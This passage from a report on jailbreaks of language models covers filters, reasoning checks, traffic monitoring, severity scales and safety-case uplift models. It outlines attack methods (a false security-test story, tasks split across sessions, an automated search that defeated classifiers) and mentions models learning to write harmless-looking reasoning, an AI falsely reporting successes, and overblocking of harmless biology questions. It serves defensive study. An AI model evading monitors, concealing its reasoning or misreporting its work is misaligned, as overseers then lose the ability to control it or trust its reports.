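Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, and a developer can check it even if users never see it. Timm and colleagues recommend this because the reasoning may show that the model is about to comply with a harmful request, even when the answer will be in code. A user can dictate the style of an answer, but the developer doesn't have to train the model to follow such instructions in its hidden reasoning.

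Timm and colleagues did not measure how many jailbreaks checking a model's reasoning would stop. A model may need little reasoning to answer a simple factual question, and the reasoning it writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. If developers penalise harmful-looking reasoning in training, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and comply with harmful requests anyway. Reasoning checks are a useful extra layer, but there is much less published evidence for them than for probes.

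### Finding ten conversations in ten million

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, ten of them malicious. Its filter detects 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

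Suppose a second, more resource-intensive check examines only the flagged conversations. It identifies 95% of the malicious ones and misclassifies 1% of the harmless ones as malicious.

| | Malicious conversations found | False alarms | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Both checks, second wrongly confirms 1% | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Both checks, second wrongly confirms 20% | 9.0 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

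The last row shows the result if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both react to any mention of a virus, so it matters that a probe and a separate classifier fail on different exchanges. Each further check also loses some real cases, in this example half a conversation on average.

The second check can be expensive without raising the total cost much. If it costs 100 times as much per conversation as the first, running it on all traffic would multiply the bill by about 100, while running it only on the flagged conversations adds about 10%. The developer can also make the first check more sensitive, since a flag no longer means a refusal. Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the whole system refused 0.05%.

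The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to flagged conversations. Interrupting one harmless conversation in a thousand is a nuisance, but closing 10,000 accounts to stop ten attackers would be indefensible. Staff time limits human review. At ten minutes per conversation, reviewing everything the first check flags would take nearly 1,700 hours, and reviewing only what an independent second check also flags would take about 18.

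The example also assumes that attackers haven't adapted to the filter. A 95% detection rate may fall to almost nothing against an attacker who has found a jailbreak for the filter. In that case, a second check that the attacker can't observe is especially valuable.

### Looking across traffic

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5, each for a few hundred dollars and hundreds of thousands of queries. By AISI's count, more than 3,700 hours of earlier human red teaming had produced one fully successful attack on the Constitutional Classifiers.

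The price is low, but so many queries are hard to hide. AISI doubts that better filters for single exchanges would be enough and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic. In the OpenAI test, AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and it says that repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned. Suppose a search takes 600,000 queries, the filter blocks half of them, and the service closes an account after 100 blocked prompts. The attacker would use up 3,000 accounts, and the service could look for signs of someone opening that many.

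The attack also required a lot of skill. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The attack is therefore more of a concern from funded teams than from curious users, at least until someone publishes a working tool. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added countermeasures.

Counting flags per account also makes the base-rate problem easier. If a user has 100 harmless conversations a month, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of five or more false alarms in a month is less than one in ten million. In practice, however, false alarms cluster. A microbiologist may set off the same filter every working day, so a service that automatically banned accounts after five flags would mostly ban people like that. Flag counts are therefore better used to choose accounts for human review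 than to close accounts automatically.

Traffic-level monitoring can also connect the parts of a task that someone has split across sessions, if the service can tell that the parts belong together. An attacker can make this difficult by using several accounts or several companies' models. Monitoring works better against someone searching for a jailbreak than against someone using an existing one, because a buyer with a new account may need only a dozen queries, none of which looks unusual.

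Some monitoring can happen after the model has answered. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan combined real-time filters with more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Offline checks can be slower and use more compute because no user is waiting for them.

### After a jailbreak is found

In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies considered it more realistic to notice when someone has found a jailbreak and quickly train the system to resist it than to prevent jailbreaks forever. The aim is to stop attackers from keeping their access for long.

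Anthropic retrained a classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards and a government order led Anthropic to suspend it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The work took about two weeks, and the new classifier wrongly flags routine coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

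A fix for one technique may leave similar techniques working, as AISI expected with OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 Sol. The software that rewords and translates training examples can turn one reported jailbreak into thousands of synthetic variants, and the developer can train the filter on all of them. But each round of retraining can make the filter block a wider range of requests, so the developer also has to measure refusals of harmless requests again.

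Developers can only respond to jailbreaks they know about. Bug bounties pay people to report them, and Anthropic's 2025 programme cost it $95,000. An external bounty for Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak after more than 1,000 hours, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic has since opened another programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Bounties work less well on people who could earn more by using or selling what they find, so developers also need to look for jailbreaks in their own traffic.

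Closing an attacker's account is quicker than retraining the model and doesn't affect other users. But it leaves the vulnerability in place, and the attacker may return under another name. The two measures work best together, because the ban slows the attacker while the model is retrained.

### What monitoring costs other users

Monitoring across conversations requires storing them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised it would store nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic doesn't train its models on this data, logs staff access to it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. A law firm or hospital that chose the service because it kept no records may still find this unacceptable.

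Some monitoring requires much less data. A service can notice that an account has triggered 500 blocks in a day by storing only the number of blocks, but recognising the parts of a split task requires the text or at least a summary. Keeping records for thirty days is also a compromise for the defender, because if somebody spreads a project evenly over three months, the service never has more than a third of it on record.

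The other drawback is that filters refuse some legitimate work. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block a much wider safety margin of probably harmless requests than those of any earlier Anthropic model. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter reaches requests that are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic believes that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

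At launch, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 were also redirected to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to VKTR. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the question later received a normal answer. In an informal, unreviewed test by seconds0, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, while Opus 4.8 blocked none.

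Overall figures don't show this concentration. Anthropic says that Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biology teacher may encounter the filter constantly and a historian never. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues also found that their filters wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than ordinary ones.

Sending a blocked request to a weaker model is better for the user than refusing it, since the weaker model can handle most routine work. It is also sensible for security as long as the weaker model lacks the dangerous capability. But it gives attackers a second target, and in Franco's tests Opus 4.8 was much easier to jailbreak on cybersecurity than Fable 5.

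Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's safeguards against using the model to develop other advanced language models, but after complaints it apologised and made them visible (Fortune, 2026). A visible block helps attackers plan their next attempt by showing them that the last one failed, but hiding the restriction leaves honest users with worse answers and no way to tell why. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined these classifiers.

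The trade-off between safety and refusing harmless requests varies between models. On Scale AI's Fortress test, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13 out of 100 and refused 21% of harmless requests, while OpenAI's o3 had a risk score of 16 and refused only 7%. A better filter can reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals, whereas moving an existing filter's threshold reduces one and increases the other.

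A wide margin makes most sense when a mistake would be very harmful and the blocked material is hard to get elsewhere, such as software flaws that no other model can find. Blocking high-school biology adds little security, because the information is in textbooks.

Verifying who professionals are is a better way to serve them than loosening the filter. Anthropic's 2025 plan already exempted some users from its filters, and the less restricted Mythos 5 is available to selected cybersecurity partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. Fable 5 blocks penetration testing for everyone until Anthropic can better limit it to people it trusts. Verification provides information about users that a filter can't get from the text, but smaller firms and independent researchers may find it hard to qualify. Exempt accounts also become targets for theft, so the service has to monitor them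 at least as closely as other accounts.

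## Cases from deployed systems and scales for rating jailbreaks

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak three days after the filters around the model entered public use. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed scale for judging it. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since each proposed one.

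### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

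Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Claude to its customers, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive, citing national security. Export controls restrict sending technology abroad, and US law can also treat giving it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

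In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no earlier government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the new safeguards first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department and Anthropic had worked together for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic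 AI models* reports.

### What Anthropic and the government disagreed about

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which unblock requests that are probably harmless anyway; narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. It classed Amazon's finding as minor. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic lists, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

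The company also objected to the remedy. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one such jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

The government's reasons are harder to set out, because according to Anthropic the letter gave no details and officials had supplied only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. There is still a reasonable case for concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills, and Amazon's researchers had got past some of them within days. Officials couldn't yet know whether the same technique would produce more on harder targets. That supports a short pause while somebody tests the technique, but it doesn't explain a ban by nationality, which as written would have left the jailbreak available to every American user.

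Anthropic's two accounts of the jailbreak also differ. On 12 June it said that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. Its 30 June account adds the demonstration code. Anthropic later published rules for Fable 5's filters, which class fixing simple or known flaws as benign but developing exploits as a high-risk use that the filters should block for everyone. Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work therefore fits the search for flaws better than the demonstration code, even if any of the other models could have written that code.

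### What outsiders could verify

The dates, the suspension and the return of both models are matters of public record, but the technical claims are much harder to check. Anthropic names the models it compared but not the vulnerabilities, the prompts or the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Anthropic is also the main source for what is publicly known about the work of Amazon's researchers, and for the report that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also mentions CAISI's review, which is evidence that the review took place but not of what it found.

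The comparison with other models also reveals little about difficult flaws. If weaker models can find the flaws in Amazon's report, those flaws were easy, and the technique might also have worked on difficult ones. A tester could collect, for example, 50 flaws that only Mythos 5 can find and try the technique on Fable 5 with each one. If it failed every time, the rule of three would put its success rate on such flaws below about 6%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5. It may have run a test like this, but its post includes no such results.

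Outsiders also can't infer much from the severity of the government's response, because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company declined to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nothing public shows that this dispute influenced the directive, but the possibility makes the directive weaker evidence of how dangerous officials believed the jailbreak to be.

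### A case of actual misuse

By 12 June, Anthropic had received no reports of a Fable 5 jailbreak that had led to harm. The espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 did have victims. Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies and, by Anthropic's account, broke into a small number of them.

The hackers told Claude that it was helping a security company with a legitimate test, and they divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did most of the technical work, while people made the main decisions. It sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated it and closed the accounts.

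Filters that judge one exchange at a time are weak against both a false story and a task divided across exchanges. Monitoring across exchanges caught the group, but only after it had broken into some of its targets. The case also shows that an attacker with a state's resources may not need to spend months of expert work searching for a sophisticated jailbreak if a false story and some patience are enough.

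### What case reports leave out

A case report can prove that something happened, but not how often it happens. Suppose three cases of serious misuse become public in a year. If half of all such cases are detected and published, there were about six in total, but if 1% are, there were about 300. Readers can't tell from the reports which estimate is closer to the truth.

Published cases are also unrepresentative. Monitoring is most likely to catch attackers who send many requests or reuse known techniques, and developers choose which of the cases they find to publish. When someone misuses an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer has a record of it. An increase in reported cases may therefore come from more misuse, better monitoring or more disclosure by developers.

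Reports from researchers are incomplete as well. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that people outside the companies need effective channels for reporting jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak and has no safe way to report it may keep quiet, and then the developer can't fix it and the public record doesn't include it.

Developers could estimate the number of unseen cases with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose automated monitoring finds 20 accounts that use jailbreaks for attacks, and tips from victims and security companies lead to 15, including 5 of those 20. The tips led to a quarter of the accounts that monitoring found. If the two methods work independently, the tips probably led to about a quarter of all such accounts, so the total is about 60. The two methods together found 30, which leaves about 30 unseen.

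The two methods are probably not independent, because both tend to catch careless attackers. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate of 60 is too low. Such an estimate would still be more informative than a count of published cases, but only the developers have the data to make it.

### Two scales for rating severity

Anthropic outlined its scale on the day the government lifted the controls and published a fuller draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), once Fable 5 was back. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Both scales cover only cyberattacks and resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

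The Forum's framework gives a jailbreak 0 to 3 points on each of four axes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each axis roughly as follows.

| Axis | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do nothing that existing models and tools don't already allow | The model is about as capable in an attack as it would be without safeguards |
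| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

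The first two axes make up the jailbreak's severity and the other two its likelihood. The Forum adds them to get a final rating from low to critical. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but developers should handle it through their usual policies and standard security ratings.

Anthropic's draft has nearly the same axes under slightly different names. The total points determine a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Whoever assigns the rating may then raise it but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous enough to require a response, a weakness with no quick fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with others.

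Adding points makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by a fixed factor. If each point on any axis tripled the risk, a jailbreak with six points would carry 3⁶, or 729, times the risk of one with none. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic in spirit, though it doesn't specify a factor.

Adding up the scores, however, would misrank a jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new. On the Forum's axes, a jailbreak with no capability gain and full marks on everything else would total 9 points. It would rank above one that completely unlocks an exceptionally capable model but has limited scope, takes some skill and is very hard to find, which might total 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5. Both scales therefore treat capability gain differently from the other axes. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. In the Forum's framework, Tom's Hardware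 reports, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

Neither scale includes data on how often attackers use a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* extends the comparison to other systems for ranking software flaws, including EPSS, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would need records of real attacks, and the public record is far too incomplete.

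### Scoring a hypothetical jailbreak

Suppose a specialist finds a disguise that makes a well-protected model write working exploits for flaws in websites. On a set of test tasks, the jailbroken model succeeds 60% of the time. The same model without safeguards succeeds 80% of the time, and the best tools available elsewhere 20%. The jailbreak therefore provides

(60 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 2/3

of the largest possible gain, which suggests 2 points out of 3. This calculation is one way to make the axis concrete, not part of the framework.

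The disguise works for several kinds of website flaw but not for writing malware or moving through a company's network, so it rates 1 for scope. Someone used to chatbots can apply it but has to restart failed attempts, which suggests 2 for ease of deployment. The specialist needed six weeks and several thousand dollars to find it, though no special access, which suggests 1 for ease of discovery.

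| | When found | After someone posts it online | After a freely available model also reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 6, but the rating falls to the bottom |

The intermediate scores are judgements, and two careful raters might easily differ by a point on several axes, so they could reach totals of 5 and 8 for the same jailbreak. Somebody should check how closely independent raters agree before developers or governments act on such ratings.

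Amazon's technique would be hard to rate. If it was as simple as Anthropic said on 12 June, many people could have found and used it, so it would score high on discovery and deployment. The rating would then depend almost entirely on capability gain, which was the main point in dispute. The scales would have given Anthropic and the government a common vocabulary, but the two sides would still have needed to agree on a test.

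### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to explain how capability gain affects a jailbreak's rating. Log4Shell is a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers. In Anthropic's hypothetical, a jailbroken model that discovers the flaw in December 2021, when no other model or tool can, earns the jailbreak a more severe rating than it would get today. Essentially the same behaviour today is rated CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

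Log4Shell's CVSS base score stays at the maximum of 10 however many scanners detect the flaw, because the score describes what an attacker could do to an unpatched server. A jailbreak rating instead describes how much a particular jailbreak adds to the attacker's options.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, is an older scale without this kind of baseline. Its formula is

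score = 10 × (0.25 V + 0.15 M + 0.3 T + 0.3 F),

where V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, T the share of test subjects for which the technique works, and F the average fidelity of the answers. A technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has a fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. It would keep that score even if an ordinary web search returned the same information. This makes the score more stable and easier to reproduce, but less useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first.

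A rating can become outdated quickly because the baseline moves. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks by about half a year, so a jailbreak that unlocks only what the best closed models can do might lose most of its capability gain in that time. A rating needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison so that later readers can tell whether it still applies.

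### When the weakest safeguards set the baseline

The moving baseline has a drawback. If one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, attackers can use it, so they gain less from jailbreaking any equally capable model. Jailbreaks of all these models, including the careless company's own, then receive lower ratings, although no system has become safer. The company's competitors also have less reason to fix jailbreaks in their own models.

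The baseline can be defended because a rating is supposed to help developers decide what to fix first. Attackers who can get the same help elsewhere will do so, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* points out. Fixing a jailbreak that adds nothing to what they can already get prevents little harm and may make the model refuse more harmless requests, as happened with Fable 5's new classifier. A poorly protected model also lowers the ratings only of jailbreaks that unlock capabilities it already has. If it can find simple flaws but not complex ones, a jailbreak that lets Fable 5 find complex ones is still severe.

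This is a good reason to use the baseline to rank jailbreaks, but not to judge how well a whole industry protects its models. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, and both models answer dangerous requests after a trivial jailbreak. If only A improves its safeguards, attackers can use B's model instead, so A's jailbreak seems unimportant. The same is true of B's. But if both companies improved their safeguards, attackers would lose access to the capability, an effect that rating each jailbreak separately doesn't capture.

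The ratings of A's and B's jailbreaks depend on whether the baseline includes what rival models do only when jailbroken. Tom's Hardware describes the Forum's baseline as what existing models and tools can do "right off the bat", which suggests that it doesn't, and that the ratings would stand. In practice, though, a model as cheap to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 was in FAR.AI's test is hardly different, for a funded attacker, from one with no safeguards.

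A better solution would be to publish two scores for capability gain. One would compare the jailbreak with everything an attacker can currently use, and developers would use it to set priorities. The other would leave out commercial services whose owners could still improve their safeguards. Open-weight models would count in both, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A large difference between the scores would mean that the danger persists mainly because some companies haven't improved their safeguards.

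The Frontier Model Forum knew of this difficulty long before it released its scale. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach.

### Who writes the scales

The companies drafting these scales also make the models whose jailbreaks the scales will rate. Anthropic is developing its draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware found the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

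Anthropic had a stake in the baseline. It had just argued that Amazon's finding didn't matter because other models could do the same, and its own scale gives such a jailbreak the lowest rating. The principle can still be right, since the same reasoning applies to ordinary security tools, and the companies know more than anyone else about how people attack their models. But a developer that scores its own jailbreaks can also choose which other models to compare them with, and a lenient choice could lower a high rating to zero.

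Ratings by outsiders would reduce this problem. NIST has long published its own CVSS scores for software flaws alongside vendors' scores, so readers can see where they differ. An outside rater of jailbreaks would need access to the model with its safeguards off, because the Forum defines the top of its main axis by what the model can do in that state. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

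## What a safety certificate should state

A safety certificate has to cover a whole system, including jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, whereas a severity rating describes a jailbreak that somebody has found. Much of the evidence for a certificate therefore comes from searches that failed or took a long time.

A statement that testers found no jailbreak means little unless readers know how long the search lasted. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours on average to jailbreak a system, with the same chance of success in every hour. A two-hour test will find nothing 95% of the time, a 40-hour test 37% of the time, and a 120-hour test 5% of the time.

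On the same assumption, testers who find nothing in H hours can be 95% confident that the average search takes longer than about H/3 hours. This is the rule of three applied to time instead of attempts. Finding nothing in 300 hours supports a claim of about 100 hours, but finding nothing in two hours supports only 40 minutes. OpenAI didn't publish how many hours its testers spent on GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for that model.

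The certificate should also state who tested the model and what they could see. Certifiers in other industries have dealt with this disclosure problem for decades.

### Certifying resistance by effort

American burglary ratings specify how long a safe resists skilled testers with particular tools, not that it is impossible to open. A TL-15 safe resists drills, picks and similar tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe resists the same tools plus cutting wheels and power saws for 30 minutes. Only the time when the tools are on the safe counts, so a 15-minute test can take hours, and the testers can repeat it until they have tried every promising approach.

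The rating also depends on where the testers attack. Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), they attack only the door and front face for some classes and the whole body for others. A thief might cut through the back of an ordinary TL-15 safe in five minutes without contradicting its rating. Similarly, a certificate for biological misuse gives a buyer no information about misuse for cyberattacks.

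US government vault doors are rated with a separate resistance time for each kind of entry. One class withstands 10 minutes of one person's work on a forced entry, but 20 hours on an entry that leaves no trace. Stealth matters for language models too, because monitoring catches a long search for a jailbreak more easily than the use of a finished one. The owner of a safe combines its rating with an alarm, so 30 minutes of resistance is enough if guards arrive in 20.

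The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying smart cards and other security products, has a more detailed measure called attack potential. Under the scheme's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), an evaluator plays an attacker of a chosen strength: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. The evaluator searches public sources for possible weaknesses, studies the design documents at all but the lowest level, tests the most promising ideas, and scores the effort each successful attack takes. The score covers five factors. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from a standards body for secure devices, gives the point ranges for four of them.

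| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) | Hours from first attempt to working jailbreak |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several experts) | Skill with language models and in the harmful field |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) | How the filters work and what triggers them |
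| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) | Queries possible before the service closes the account |

The fifth factor is equipment, which for a jailbreak would mean computing power and the attacker's own models. Certifiers still use these factors. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) lists them for hardware under the European Union's certification scheme.

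A product fails if the evaluator finds a weakness that an attacker of the chosen strength could exploit. If only a stronger attacker could exploit it, the product can still pass, and the evaluator reports the weakness as a residual vulnerability. This rule suits language models because it lets an auditor certify a system that still has jailbreaks. If one jailbreak meant failure, every system that AISI had tested by the end of 2025 would have failed.

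For language models, the points for time would need finer steps below a week, where most of the published search times lie. Any attack that takes less than a week scores 1 for time, so the system that AISI broke in ten minutes and the one that took more than seven hours would get the same score. GlobalPlatform also notes that existing evaluations don't really consider attacks in several parts. That would be a serious gap for language models, since an attacker can split a harmful task across conversations.

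The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, because carrying it out may be easy once someone publishes a script. It then adds the two scores together. A certificate for a language model should report them separately, because posting a jailbreak online removes the effort of finding it, and a total would hide that change.

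Some of the scheme's less prominent rules would also help. Before testing, the evaluator must check that the product is properly installed and configured as the certificate states. OpenAI once gave AISI a wrongly configured version of GPT-5.5. Under this rule, a certifier would have had to stop until the right version arrived. The evaluator must also report the amount and depth of testing, and document each test well enough for someone else to repeat it. For language models, this last rule works only if the detailed records stay confidential, because anyone who read them could repeat the successful jailbreaks.

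How much an evaluator should report about attacks beyond the certified level is less clear. The Swedish certification authority's guidance, FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, only requires evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities in the next category up, because they rarely notice much harder ones. For a language model, the auditor should report every jailbreak found, because a new tool or a leaked prompt can make a difficult attack easy within days.

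### From red-team hours to attackers who succeed

A regulator still can't tell from a time or a score whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state what their safeguards should prevent, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then judge whether the evidence and the plan are enough. Outside parties should gather some of the evidence or review it. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by researchers at the institute, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, presents a quantitative method for making that final judgement.

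The method comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their safety case concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and only a project of more than two weeks counts as an attempt. The developer proceeds as follows:

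1. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see them.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours.
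3. The developer doesn't actually ban the red-teamers, because they would then spend most of the test opening accounts. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their curves. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.
4. The developer combines the curves, extends them beyond the length of the test, and uses them to estimate how many attackers would give up.

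The last step relies on what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time t that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the probability that an attempt of that length succeeds. The extra risk from the protected model is

U = a · D · [∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt − ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt],

where p₁ is the success probability with the protected model and p₀ the probability with no such model. The red-team curves come in through p₁. If an attacker makes Q useful requests per day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, then

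p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₂(r/Q),

where p₂ is the success probability with an unprotected model. In other words, the attacker gets the same help, but later.

Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt. Each needs answers to 60 requests, can use two answers a day, and has a 10% chance of succeeding after getting them all. Someone without the model would need 200 days to have the same chance. The share of people who persist for a given time is an assumption.

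| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 200 | 2% | 0.2 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Safeguards that cost two days per request | 150 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A universal jailbreak that takes ten days to find | 40 | 30% | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The last two rows show why auditors should look for universal jailbreaks. In this example, safeguards that slow every request remove more than nine tenths of the uplift. If an attacker can find one technique in ten days and reuse it, the safeguards remove only about a quarter of the uplift.

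Account bans lengthen the project. If the attacker in the third row loses an account five times and needs three days to replace it each time, the project takes 165 days instead of 150. The model does not include the risk of arrest, although the hypothetical developer reports serious cases to the police. If each of the 60 requests carried a 1% chance of arrest, about 45% of the attackers who persisted would be caught before they finished, and successes would fall from 0.5 to about 0.27 a year.

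The estimate also has to allow for a jailbreak that appears after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak became available to everyone. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because most attackers still had weeks of work to do. In that case, a developer's commitment to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month would be soon enough.

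This reasoning works less well for cyberattacks. An AI agent can work through hundreds of turns far faster than a novice can learn to grow cells, so an attack might be over in much less than a month. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem, and they also think the argument is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. A certificate for a model with strong hacking skills would need a response time in hours or days, or safeguards that don't depend on a quick response.

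The estimates of how many attempts attackers make, how much damage they do and how long they persist come from surveys of experts, since nobody has good data on them. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If the experts overestimate the number of attempts tenfold, every uplift in the table is ten times too high, but the safeguards still remove the same share of it. An auditor can therefore report the proportional reduction with more confidence than the absolute risk, though the proportion still depends on a guess about how many people would persist for five months.

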